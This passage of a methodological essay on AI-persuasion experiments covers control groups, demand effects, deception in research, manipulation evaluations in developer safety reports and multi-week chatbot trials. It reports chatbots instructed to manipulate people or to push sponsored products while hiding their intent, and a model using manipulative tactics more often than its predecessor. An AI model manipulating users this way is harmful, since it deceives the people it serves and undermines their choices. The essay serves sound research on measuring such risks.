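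Using one-sided cards as the control probably produces a lower odds ratio in every domain than using a control group that received no persuasion. If 20% of the health participants would have strengthened their view without seeing any arguments, the explicitly steered chatbot's odds ratio against that baseline would be about 5.7. The cards are a reasonable comparison for measuring what a chatbot adds to existing one-sided material, but not for measuring its total influence.

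The cards also differ from the chatbot in format. A conversation takes effort, responds to what a person writes and may hold attention longer. Each of these could raise the odds ratio even if the arguments were the same. An active control would remove much of this difference.

### Other choices that could shift the odds ratio

The study used invented products and charities, so participants had no experience of the "Future Innovation Fund" or the supplements that might make them resist a sales pitch. This could raise the odds ratio if inexperience helps the chatbot persuade them more than it helps the card. But the model also had no information about these products beyond what the researchers gave it. Participants in the health experiments rated the chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than participants in the other domains did, and this probably lowered the odds ratio for health.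 Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have kept it close to the supplied information.

Participants believed that they could donate part of a $3 bonus, but the charities did not exist. Anyone who suspected this had less reason to choose as they would with real money. In the public policy experiments, about 12% of the control group and 15% of the explicit steering group donated. Suppose these were the true rates among people who believed the charity was real, but a fifth of each group did not believe it and chose at random. Donations would rise to about 20% and 22%, and the odds ratio would fall from 1.29 to 1.16. Suspicion that affects both groups equally therefore tends to make an effect look smaller. If talking to a pushy chatbot made people more suspicious than reading cards did, and suspicious people refused to donate, the odds ratio would fall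 further.

The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window to stop them from looking up the charities. This also kept participants from checking what the chatbot said. The control group was under the same ban, but a chatbot can produce new and possibly false claims in every reply, so preventing checks could help the chatbot more. The ban probably raised the odds ratio compared with ordinary browsing, unless the claims were mostly true and a search would have confirmed them. A clear benefit of the ban was that it made it harder for participants to have another chatbot write their replies.

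Participants had to complete at least five exchanges with the chatbot, whereas people outside a study can leave after one irritating reply. This requirement probably raises the odds ratio by giving the chatbot more chances to produce an argument that works. In the health experiments, it may have lowered the ratio by making people sit through the same points again.

Each participant saw a petition that agreed with their view at the end of the study, and a signature counted if the petition also matched the persuader's goal. A chatbot could therefore win more signatures by changing people's views without making anyone more willing to act. Suppose 50% of the control group and 60% of the explicit steering group ended up on the persuader's side, and in each group 67% of these people signed. The signing rates would be 33.5% and 40.2%, almost exactly what the study found. Signatures are a useful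 check that people will stand by a stated opinion, but they are not independent of that opinion.

Participants who invested their $1 bonus could end up with $2, $1 or 50 cents. If these results were equally likely, the investment would be worth about $1.17 on average, so a sensible person might well invest. In the control group, 52% did. The odds ratio of 1.52 shows that the chatbot influenced people's choices, but many of the people it influenced may have made a good decision. The measure also appears to count anyone who invested in their final strategy, including people who had rejected the chatbot's advice about which fund to choose.

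The net effect of these biases is unknown, so the result cannot be corrected for them. The browser ban and the compulsory exchanges probably inflated the chatbot's advantage, while the one-sided cards and any suspicion about the charities probably reduced it.

### Real signatures and changed opinions

Researchers can measure real actions if the actions are harmless. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and consent to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The two experiments involved 14,779 UK adults. The control group talked to an AI about an unrelated, non-political topic.

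Persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the explicitly steered chatbot raised petition signing by about 7 points, but the control group had read one-sided arguments. Comparing the figures therefore does not show that it is easier to persuade people to sign real petitions than invented ones.

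These results are strong evidence that AI persuasion can affect what people do, not just how they answer rating scales. As with the real donations described earlier, some people may have signed to be agreeable, but signing required giving a campaign their real email address, and they could abandon the form at any point.

The researchers also compared effects on attitudes with effects on actions. In the first experiment, they tested 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type and found no significant correlation between how much a combination increased support for a petition and how many signatures it won (0.05). In the second, they compared eight persuasion strategies and again found no significant correlation (0.18).

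With so few data points, the true correlations could be substantial. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The strategies in the second experiment also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Because these correlations compare strategies rather than people, individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

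Other results are better evidence that changing opinions and prompting action work differently. Telling the model to provide facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies at winning signatures. Conditions in which people reported learning more also had larger effects on attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from existing supporters, whom a chatbot can get to sign without changing their opinions.

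An evaluation that measures only attitudes could therefore rank models or tactics in the wrong order for someone worried about behaviour. But the evidence covers only actions that take little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were paid to pay attention, and that signing a petition is much easier than getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

### A book or a dollar

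Shopping tasks can also give choices real consequences. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
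|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot promoting sponsored books | 61.2% |
| Chatbot promoting them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot promoting them while hiding its intent | 40.7% |

The neutral chatbot is the kind of active control that the Google DeepMind study lacked. Switching from a search engine to the neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of participants who chose a sponsored book, while telling the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34.4 percentage points. The conversational format therefore accounts for little of the effect.

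Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of real conviction, because people who had chosen a book only to go along with the chatbot should have been more willing to give it up. This is a fair argument against mere politeness, but the books in the catalogue cost an average of $7.40, and about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar. Most participants in every group barely wanted the book they had chosen, and people are easy to steer between options they care little about.

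The cash choice gives a more cautious estimate of the chatbot's commercial influence. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same 35% rate, about 21% of those who used the promoting chatbot would have kept a sponsored book, compared with 8% of those who used the search engine. The gap would be about 14 points instead of 39. Even so, the books were free, and people spending their own money might be more careful.

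The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. Most people kept their book, but the share doing so fell by about 5 points in each of the three groups with a promoting chatbot, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with the search engine. This second choice comes closer than most measures to testing for manipulation, because it shows whether people stand by a decision once they know how someone influenced it.

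However, telling participants in a debriefing that the study was about manipulation is also a cue to feel manipulated. Participants who had seen warnings and labels from the start changed their minds about as often as those who had not, although the debriefing told them less that was new. Some of the reversals may therefore be a response to the debriefing itself. The wish to appear consistent could instead have reduced reversals, since changing a choice means admitting to having been fooled.

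Participants had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, which may have made them more alert than ordinary shoppers. Even so, only 22% of those who used the chatbot that openly promoted products without labels reported any bias. The researchers later found they could not deliver the e-books and paid the price in cash instead. Neither they nor the participants knew this during the experiment, so it could not have affected the choices.

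### From a measured effect to a claim about risk

Suppose a study finds that a model changes beliefs more often than its control condition does. The conclusion that releasing the model would cause serious harm needs several further premises:

1. **The change is sincere.** Demand effects could inflate it, particularly if a chatbot makes the study's purpose more obvious than a set of cards does.
2. **Manipulation caused it.** The Google DeepMind results are also compatible with ordinary arguments doing most of the work.
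3. **People would have such conversations anyway.** Assigned exposure guarantees an audience that a real manipulator would have to find.
4. **The effect survives higher stakes and other sources of information.** Someone investing their savings can search the web, ask a relative or wait a week.
5. **The change is bad for the person.** The researchers chose at random which fund the chatbot would recommend, so some participants moved towards the safer one.
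6. **The model adds to what manipulators can already do.** Beating six cards does not show that a chatbot would beat a practised human fraudster.

A positive result supports only the claim that the model can influence people under the study's conditions. This is still useful, because a model that could not influence anyone in such favourable conditions would be less worrying.

The opposite conclusion, that a model is safe because a study found no effect, also depends on premises that can fail:

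1. **The study was large enough.** A small sample can miss a sizeable effect.
2. **The control condition was not itself persuasive.** With the health cards as the comparison, a chatbot that strengthened the beliefs of 59% of people appeared to do almost nothing.
3. **The researchers got the most out of the model.** Akbulut and colleagues did not test highly personalised manipulation, or voice and video. A determined manipulator could also keep a conversation going for months.
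4. **They measured the right outcome.** A strategy that barely changes attitudes may still get supporters to act.
5. **No small group is much more vulnerable.** Suppose a chatbot makes a harmful choice 30 points more likely among 1% of people and has no effect on the rest. The average effect would be 0.3 points, far too small for most experiments to detect, but it would mean 3,000 additional harmful choices among a million users.
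6. **Low stakes did not hide the effect.** An appeal to fear may have little force when the danger is a poor choice of imaginary supplement. The same words might work on someone who is really ill.

The limit on harm leaves participants with little to lose, so they may be easier to sway because they have no reason to be careful. But it may also make tactics that depend on fear or desperation look weaker than they are.

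### In safety reports and European rules

Google DeepMind used a smaller version of its manipulation study when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Of the 610 participants in the UK, 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 saw cards. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the cards on most measures, and the company found no significant difference between the two models. It concluded that the results were not close to the alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability level for manipulation.

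Comparing two models in the same experiment is sensible because the tasks, the cards and most artifacts are the same for both. But if half of the 421 participants talked to each model, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 14 percentage points or more. For beliefs, the difference would have to be even larger, because strengthening and flipping each apply to only some participants. The finding therefore rules out a dramatic increase in influence over the older model, but a moderate increase is still possible.

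The actions in that experiment were a donation and a petition, as in the public policy task. The later study found its largest odds ratios in finance, and large differences between India and the other two countries. The earlier experiment could not have revealed either result because it was limited to British participants and those two actions.

Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without adversarial instructions. This had little effect on the decision, because the company judges the critical level mainly by whether the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour. That criterion suits a threshold based on severe harm, but it gives little weight to process harm.

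Google DeepMind's current framework explains the choice of control group. It defines the additional harm from a model relative to a world without generative AI, and the cards stand in for that world. They are a weak substitute because people can already manipulate others without AI, using phone calls, fake reviews and trained sales staff. A human persuader would be a better comparison for judging additional risk, as in the earlier donation contest between an AI and professional canvassers.

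According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful results. Article 5 of the Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An ethical experiment cannot produce that harm, so anyone who cites one as evidence of a likely violation has to extrapolate from a few dollars or a change on a rating scale to significant harm. A developer who cites a null result has to extrapolate from no effect in the experiment to no significant harm outside it.

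Other developers have begun to assess manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it among the potentially dangerous capabilities the company evaluates, alongside cybersecurity and weapons. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that appears to follow the European Code, includes harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. It also has sections on rigorous evaluation, independent external assessors and monitoring after release. Monitoring could show how often people have conversations like the ones participants were assigned and what they do afterwards, which an experiment before release cannot.

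## Ways to measure and reduce artifacts within a paid study

Many artifacts come from choices that researchers can change while still using paid participants. Researchers can measure how much an artifact affects the results, hide the study's purpose, make the groups' experiences more alike, or set more natural tasks. Each method has drawbacks, and some undo the benefits of others.

### Asking participants what they guessed

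The cheapest check is an awareness question, such as "What do you think this study was about?" Researchers ask it after the last measurement, so that it cannot affect the results, but before the debriefing, which would reveal the answer. They can then compare how many people in each group guessed the hypothesis. Correct guesses are less likely to bias the comparison if 30% of both groups make them than if 60% of the treatment group and 10% of the control group do.

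*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) used a related question, asking people for their overall impressions of an AI agent. The researchers marked the answers that mentioned an ulterior motive or another sign of manipulation, and compared how common these were with different agents. This measures suspicion of the AI, which is easier to ask about than the researchers' aims.

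*Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants usually have only vague ideas about a study's purpose. But people who know the purpose may not admit it, as in the experiment by Nichols and Maner described earlier. People seem to reveal slightly more in a computer questionnaire than in an interview. Offering a small reward for a correct guess also seems to help slightly, but it encourages people who have no idea to make one up.

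If some participants correctly guess the study's purpose, it is safer to report the result for everyone before excluding them. Like excluding suspected AI users, excluding correct guessers can unbalance the groups, because a chatbot conversation may make the purpose obvious mainly to attentive people in the treatment group.

### Adding demand on purpose

An awareness question does not show whether a guess changed anyone's answers. To find out, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed adding demand deliberately. Researchers tell some people in both the treatment and control groups that they expect high answers, and tell others that they expect low ones. If the answers people would give without any wish to please lie between these extremes, the true effect lies between two bounds:

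**lower bound = lowest treatment mean − highest control mean**

**upper bound = highest treatment mean − lowest control mean**

The numbers in this example are invented. They show average support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Researchers say they expect low support | Researchers say they expect high support |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a persuasive chatbot | 58 | 64 |
| Did not talk to a chatbot | 48 | 52 |

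The lower bound is 58 − 52 = 6 points, and the upper bound is 64 − 48 = 16 points. Demand could account for part of the measured effect, but not all of it. If the highest control mean had been 60 instead of 52, the lower bound would have been −2, and demand could have explained the whole effect. The four means also contain random error, so researchers need a confidence interval that accounts for both demand and random error.

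The bounds depend on three assumptions:

- On average, people who hear that the researchers expect high answers do not respond by giving lower ones, and the reverse.
- The explicit statement is at least as strong a cue as any hint already in the study.
- The statement does not change how people understand the task itself.

De Quidt and colleagues tried the method in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 tasks, mostly games about sharing or investing money. A weak statement told participants only that the researchers expected them to give more, or to give less, and the two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. A strong statement told participants they would "do us a favor" by giving more or less, and the difference was 0.6 standard deviations. The two statements changed participants' beliefs about the hypothesis by similar amounts, so participants'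 guesses about the hypothesis would not have shown how much their behavior changed.

In one task, people alternated between pressing two keys for ten minutes, either for no extra pay or for one cent per 100 points. The weak statements gave a range of 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations for the effect of pay, and the strong ones gave a range of 0.23 to 1.21. Even the wider range excludes zero, so a wish to please the researchers cannot explain why people worked harder for money.

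The choice of wording would matter more in a study of AI persuasion. Suppose a study with a control group found a 12.6-point effect, as large as the shift in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, with the same standard deviation of about 27 points, and the effect fell midway between its bounds. The bounds would be about 9 and 16 points using the average response to the weak statements in each group, but about −4 and 29 points using the average response to the strong ones.

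De Quidt and colleagues consider the weak wording sufficient for most studies, but it may not be enough for a before-and-after persuasion study, where the repeated ratings already give participants a strong hint. The strong wording would be safer there, but it might leave the researchers unable to rule out an effect of zero.

The first assumption is also less likely to hold for politics. When de Quidt and colleagues had people play a money game twice, adding the strong statement the second time, about 65% moved in the requested direction and 5% moved the opposite way. People may be less willing to shift their political opinions on request, as the response to forewarning suggests. If enough of them move the opposite way, the averages will be in the wrong order and the bounds will be meaningless.

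The full method needs at least four groups instead of two. Researchers can avoid the extra groups by repeating a question at the end of the study with the statement added. This was done in the repeated games, where the responses were about as large as those in separate groups. In a persuasion study this would take only one extra question, but people who have just given a rating may stick to it to appear consistent.

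### Cover stories and disguised follow-ups

A cover story is an explanation of a study that keeps participants from guessing the hypothesis. It can be true. Tabach told volunteers that the research was about how people use AI writing tools, which was accurate but broader than the research question, whether a warning about detection software would change their writing.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants believed they were testing an AI assistant on a live Reddit discussion, but the researchers had generated the comments with ChatGPT and the assistant's output with Claude. This gave everyone the same discussion and everyone within a group the same AI output, and it avoided disturbing real Reddit users. The researchers explained all of this to participants at the end.

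Filler questions, which are unrelated to the hypothesis, make the important question less conspicuous. A question about rent control attracts less attention among ten questions about transport, schools and taxes. But each added question lengthens the study, and bored participants answer more carelessly. Researchers can also give participants an unrelated reason for reading a text, such as checking it for errors.

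There is little direct evidence of how much bias these techniques remove. Given Mummolo and Peterson's null results, hiding the hypothesis probably helps little in political survey experiments, but it should help more in before-and-after persuasion studies.

Researchers can also measure the outcome again in a survey that seems unrelated to the experiment. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) calls this an obfuscated follow-up. Days or weeks after the experiment, a survey company sends the treatment and control groups an ordinary invitation. The new survey has a different consent form and layout, and asks about several other subjects before it measures the outcome. The World Bank's *Development Impact* blog suggests having a different organisation run it.

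Nobody receives a treatment in the second survey, and both groups see the same questions. Unless participants recognise that the two surveys are connected, they have little reason to please the original researchers. The ten-month follow-up of AI and human persuaders lacked this protection because it openly repeated the original questions.

A smaller effect in a disguised follow-up is ambiguous, since real changes of opinion also fade. Researchers could separate fading from demand effects by randomly assigning people to either a disguised follow-up or one openly linked to the study, both on the same day. Suppose a chatbot's effect is 10 points at first, and a week later it is 7 points in the open survey and 5 in the disguised one. Fading would account for about 3 points of the drop, and the open survey's cues for another 2. This comparison needs a large sample, because each estimate comes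 from only half of the participants and some people will not return.

The disguise also complicates debriefing. If researchers explain the experiment at the end of the first session, participants may recognise the subject in the second survey, and correcting the chatbot's false claims may reverse the effect being measured. If researchers wait until after the second survey, participants may believe those claims for weeks.

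### The dispute over deception

Most researchers accept that a study can withhold its hypothesis, but they disagree about whether it can tell participants things that are untrue. In *Experimental methods*, Gneezy distinguishes lying from deception with the example of a 58-year-old man who says he is closer to 50 than to 40. This is true, but the listener may conclude that he is in his late forties. Experimental economists generally forbid lies but tolerate some misleading omissions, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider papers that use deception.

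The American Psychological Association allows deception only if no effective honest alternative is feasible, researchers explain the deception afterwards, and participants can withdraw their data. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* says that even psychologists who defend deception regard it as a last resort, and lists the need to avoid demand effects among the usual justifications.

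The economists' strongest argument against deception is that people who learn in a debriefing that one researcher lied may doubt what another tells them in a later experiment, including promises about payment. Tim Cason, a former editor of *Experimental Economics*, told Gneezy half-jokingly that the journal might publish a paper that used deception but would then reject every later paper from the same laboratory.

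The evidence for this harm is mixed. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants, told them so, and invited people back for a second study. The deception affected who returned and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. A later study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch, described in the Psychonomic Society's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, found no such harm among more than 600 people. Those who had experienced deception before were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people did not behave measurably differently. However, the later study would have missed people who stopped taking part in research because they had been deceived, and the 2008 experiment suggests that deception changes who comes back.

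A ban on deception in economics experiments offers little protection online, where the same people take studies from every field. Gneezy therefore proposes keeping the ban in physical laboratories and adopting a "no-lying" rule online, which would still permit some misleading omissions. Most studies of AI persuasion could follow the no-lying rule, since they can withhold the hypothesis without telling participants anything false.

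*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on reliance, found that about a third of them used a simulated AI instead of a working system. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants were meant to believe that an autonomous AI was judging the same moral problems as they were. A member of the research team was secretly playing recordings in a robotic voice, so everyone in a condition heard the same answers, but some participants may have seen through the story.

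Economists and participants object to different research practices. In a survey by Charness, Samek and van de Ven, summarised in Evidence Base's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, economists rated the use of accomplices or bots as one of the most deceptive practices. Students were more bothered by studies that took more work than they had expected.

Researchers can often control an AI's errors without lying. Almog used real predictions from an existing set of images and told participants how accurate the predictions were. Chatbot researchers could similarly collect real answers in advance, choose how many wrong ones to include, and describe them accurately. Collins argues that language models have weakened the technical excuse for faking AI, because researchers can now easily build a working system for an experiment.

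Deception is harder to avoid when a study tests the effects of a false belief. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested what happens when people wrongly believe an AI is helping them. This belief raised participants' expectations but not their performance. The researchers explained the deception afterwards and gave everyone another chance to withdraw.

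Routinely deceiving participants could also undermine the demand bounds. As de Quidt and colleagues point out, participants who are used to second-guessing researchers may not believe a statement about what the researchers expect. The averages would then barely move, and the bounds would be misleadingly narrow.

### Making the groups more alike

Active controls give both groups a similar experience, so the artifacts they share cancel out. If one group talks to a chatbot about rent control and the other talks to the same chatbot about gardening, both have typed for ten minutes, know they are dealing with an AI, and are equally tired. A difference in their views on rent control is then more likely to come from the chatbot's arguments.

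The gardening group still has much less reason to think the researchers expect its views on rent control to change, so this design does not equalise demand. Having the second chatbot argue against rent control makes the conversations more alike but can make the demand problem worse. Suppose each chatbot shifts people's real views by 6 points in the direction it argues, and politeness adds 2 points to each group's reported shift. The measured gap between the groups will be 16 points instead of 12.

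Comparing AI persuaders with human persuaders comes closer to equalising demand. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) randomly assigned 888 people to take a quiz alone, with a human persuader or with an AI persuader. The difference between the two persuaded groups shows what the AI adds when everyone faces an attempt at persuasion, and the difference between the AI group and the people who worked alone shows the AI's total influence.

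However, human partners are expensive and unreliable. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) asked 152 people to complete five rounds each, but dropouts and problems matching partners reduced the average to 2.7. Of the 413 rounds, the researchers excluded 47 because nobody finished them and 182 because the person to be persuaded had not started with the best option.

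The participants in that experiment did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI until the end. Describing the partner the same way to everyone reduces the AI placebo effect, although long, instant replies may still reveal that it is an AI. If everyone knows they are using an AI, researchers should describe it in the same words to every group, unless the description is what they are testing. Calling it "an advanced assistant" in one group and "a chatbot" in the other would mix the effect of the name with the effect of the system.

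Researchers and software can also treat the groups differently. Blinding prevents this by hiding group assignments from them. People and AI models that grade answers or look for signs of manipulation should see the text without a group label. Blinding takes little effort, but it often fails in persuasion studies because graders can tell the group from the transcript, for example when it is full of arguments for rent control.

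Experimenters who can't be blinded can reduce their influence by waiting to speak with participants until after the choices being studied. Almog hosted every video call and knew which participants expected a review of their AI use. But the calls took place after participants had made all their choices, so Almog's manner could not have influenced those choices.

### Giving people more natural tasks

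People may use an AI differently when the work is their own. In one experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants wrote an assigned email without help and then asked an AI for feedback over several rounds, so they were working on their own text and knew what they wanted to say. Letting people bring their own emails or questions would be more natural still, but it would make errors harder to identify, since there may be no agreed right answer and no two participants would bring the same question.

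*ChatBench* (2025) had participants answer set questions with a chatbot, which they could use however they liked as long as they sent it at least one message. Some people had to attempt each question alone first, while others had the chatbot from the start. The solo attempt gives a clear baseline, but the researchers suspected that it changes how people then use the AI, and that most people outside a study would go straight to the chatbot.

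Making the AI optional would be more realistic, but it requires many more participants. If only 40% of the people with access use the AI, the average effect is smaller, and detecting it just as reliably takes about six times as many people.

Realistic error rates are expensive too. If each person answers 40 questions, researchers need 100 people to observe 1,000 responses to wrong answers when the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and 1,250 people when it is wrong 2% of the time. A cheaper compromise is to randomly assign people to different error rates, such as 25%, 10% and 5%. If overreliance rises as errors become rarer, the overreliance measured at 25% is probably lower than in everyday use.

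Paying for correct answers gives people a reason to check the AI, as the maze experiments showed, but it does not always improve their reasoning. Gneezy describes a test by Enke and colleagues in which people had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. About 20% succeeded when the rule was abstract, and about 60% when it concerned the drinking age in a bar. Raising the reward from nothing to several months' salary made no significant difference in either version. If participants in a reliance study misunderstand the task, clearer wording may help more than a larger bonus.

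Small payments do not reliably remove demand effects either. In the money games of de Quidt and colleagues, people playing for small sums responded to the researchers' stated expectations about as strongly as people making hypothetical choices. Larger sums might work better, as might the outcomes described earlier that cost participants money.

### Preregistration and shared platforms

Preregistration means publishing a study's hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to try 20 analyses and report only the one that worked. But a preregistered study with a revealing consent form or a badly chosen control group will still produce a biased result, because preregistration doesn't change how participants react to the study.

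Shared research platforms make studies easier to repeat. The experiment with quiz takers ran on Empirica, a system for online experiments with many simultaneous participants. HARP lets researchers reuse the same settings with a live model. Without such tools, another team may fail to repeat a result only because its chatbot behaves differently.

If five laboratories repeat a study exactly, with the same chat window, consent form and before-and-after sliders, their results may agree because they share the same bias. A shared platform is more useful against artifacts when researchers change only the suspected cause, such as the cover story. Zhu and colleagues had not begun collecting data for their example study when they presented HARP in July 2026, so its practical benefits are still unproven.

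### When remedies conflict

Candid consent is hard to reconcile with hiding a study's purpose, because forewarning people can weaken the effect being measured. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) disclosed the information in two stages. The consent form said that participants would talk to an AI that mimics human behaviour and that others might analyse their conversations. The researchers revealed the chatbot's conversational strategies only later, during an interview, and then let people withdraw their data.

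Hiding part of a study from participants until the debriefing is reasonable when that part is harmless. It is harder to defend when a chatbot will make false claims about medicine, because a participant might act on them before the debriefing. Researchers could instead warn all participants that they may encounter inaccurate or one-sided claims, though the warning may reduce the measured effect.

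Other remedies, in practice, reduce one artifact but introduce another. Recording keystrokes helps detect AI-written answers but also reminds people that someone is watching. Blocking other websites, like the browser ban described earlier, stops people from using a second chatbot but also from checking facts.

| Artifact | Method | Main cost | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand effects | Broad cover story and filler questions | Longer study, less informed participants | Candid consent |
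| Demand effects | Stating the expected result to measure the response | At least four groups, or repeated questions | Hiding the purpose from the same people |
| Demand effects | Disguised follow-up survey | People who do not return, effects that fade | Prompt debriefing |
| Observation effects | Recording less, with nobody watching live | Less information about behaviour | Detecting AI-written answers |
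| AI placebo effect | Same description of the AI in every group | Expectations still affect the average | Telling people whether their partner is human |
| Effects of having any conversation | Active control | More conversations to pay for | Measuring the total effect against no conversation |
| Researchers' expectations | Blinding people and software to the groups | Extra preparation | Watching conversations for harm |
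| AI-written answers | Blocking pasting and other websites | Frustrated participants | Letting people check claims |
| Assigned exposure | Optional use of the AI | Many more participants | Measuring its effect on everyone |
| Unrealistic error rates | Rare errors | More participants or longer sessions | Precise estimates of overreliance |
| Low effort | Pay for accuracy | Larger budget | Studying people who have little at stake |

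## Field experiments, covert studies and usage logs

All of these remedies keep participants in a paid session whose date and subject the researchers chose. To avoid that setting, researchers can follow paid participants for days or weeks, experiment on people who do not know they are taking part, or study records of conversations that people had for their own reasons.

| Approach | Removes or reduces | Leaves in place | Adds |
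|---|---|---|---|
| Trials lasting days or weeks | Novelty, measurement straight after one conversation | Demand effects, observation effects, assigned exposure | Daily quotas, dropout, repeated questionnaires |
| Covert experiments | Demand effects, forewarning by a consent form, careless answers for pay | The audience and customs of the place where they happen | Little control over who reads what, harm without consent |
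| Usage logs | Reactions to being in a study | Users' awareness that a company stores their messages | Classification errors, no comparison group |

### Trials lasting days or weeks

Three large trials show what longer studies can add. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, tested how daily use of ChatGPT affects loneliness and dependence on AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people grow attached to a chatbot that tries to befriend them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study separate from the manipulation experiments, tested whether people respond differently to a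 chatbot that has personal information about them.

| Trial | Participants | Required use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 analysed | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text instead of voice, free choice of topic instead of set topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, of whom 89% finished | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | Colder versions of the chatbot, UK policy instead of personal topics, a separate group with one conversation |
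| Akbulut and colleagues | 1,107 completed the first session and 999 completed all five | 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days | A chatbot with no information about the user |

A longer trial can show whether a first impression lasts. In the companionship trial, people rated chatbots from 0 to 100 on how engaging they were. After the first conversation, the warm, friendly versions scored 11 points higher than the cold, formal ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A single-session study would have measured only the 11-point gap. Ratings of the cold versions rose over the same period, so boredom with compulsory conversations doesn't explain the change.

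The daily quota also creates an artifact. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial chatted for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, just over the required five, and the average hardly changed in four weeks. The requirement probably determined how much most people used ChatGPT more than its appeal did. About 72% had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika, yet the researchers gave a third of the participants a personal topic to discuss every day.

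Participants who chatted longer were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their loneliness at the start. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people chatted beyond the minimum. Someone who had a bad month may have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

The same problem affects a comparison that looks randomized. The researchers reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent. But the most expressive voice version led people to talk for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Someone who chats for six minutes a day is about average in the expressive voice group but unusually keen in the text group, so comparing people with equal minutes compares different kinds of people.

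Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was also no group to show what would have happened without it. Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by giving another 1,506 people a single conversation and questioning them again a month later; 87% completed the study. Because a month had passed for both groups, comparing them shows what the additional conversations contributed. The researchers found no discernible benefit to emotional and social health from four weeks of use.

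In the personalisation trial, participants felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent with each session, whether or not it had information about them. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure, which is plausible. But the trial had no control group that answered the daily questions without talking to a chatbot, so part of the increase could also come from a growing wish to give the expected answer. Observation effects may fade over several days, but each new questionnaire reminds participants that someone is measuring their feelings about the chatbot. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable because all groups answered the same questions, and it found no difference in closeness.

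Daily measurement also exposed an artifact. After the first session, people whose chatbot could remember earlier conversations said they were less likely to follow its advice than the control group did, by 0.35 standard deviations, even though there were no earlier conversations to remember yet. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's instructions for personalising replies, which the control chatbot did not have, caused the difference. If they had measured willingness to follow advice only once, later in the week, they might have attributed the difference to memory.

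The end of a trial can also affect its results. In the companionship trial, participants' sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. A commercial service can also change or close, but its users don't normally know the date from the start.

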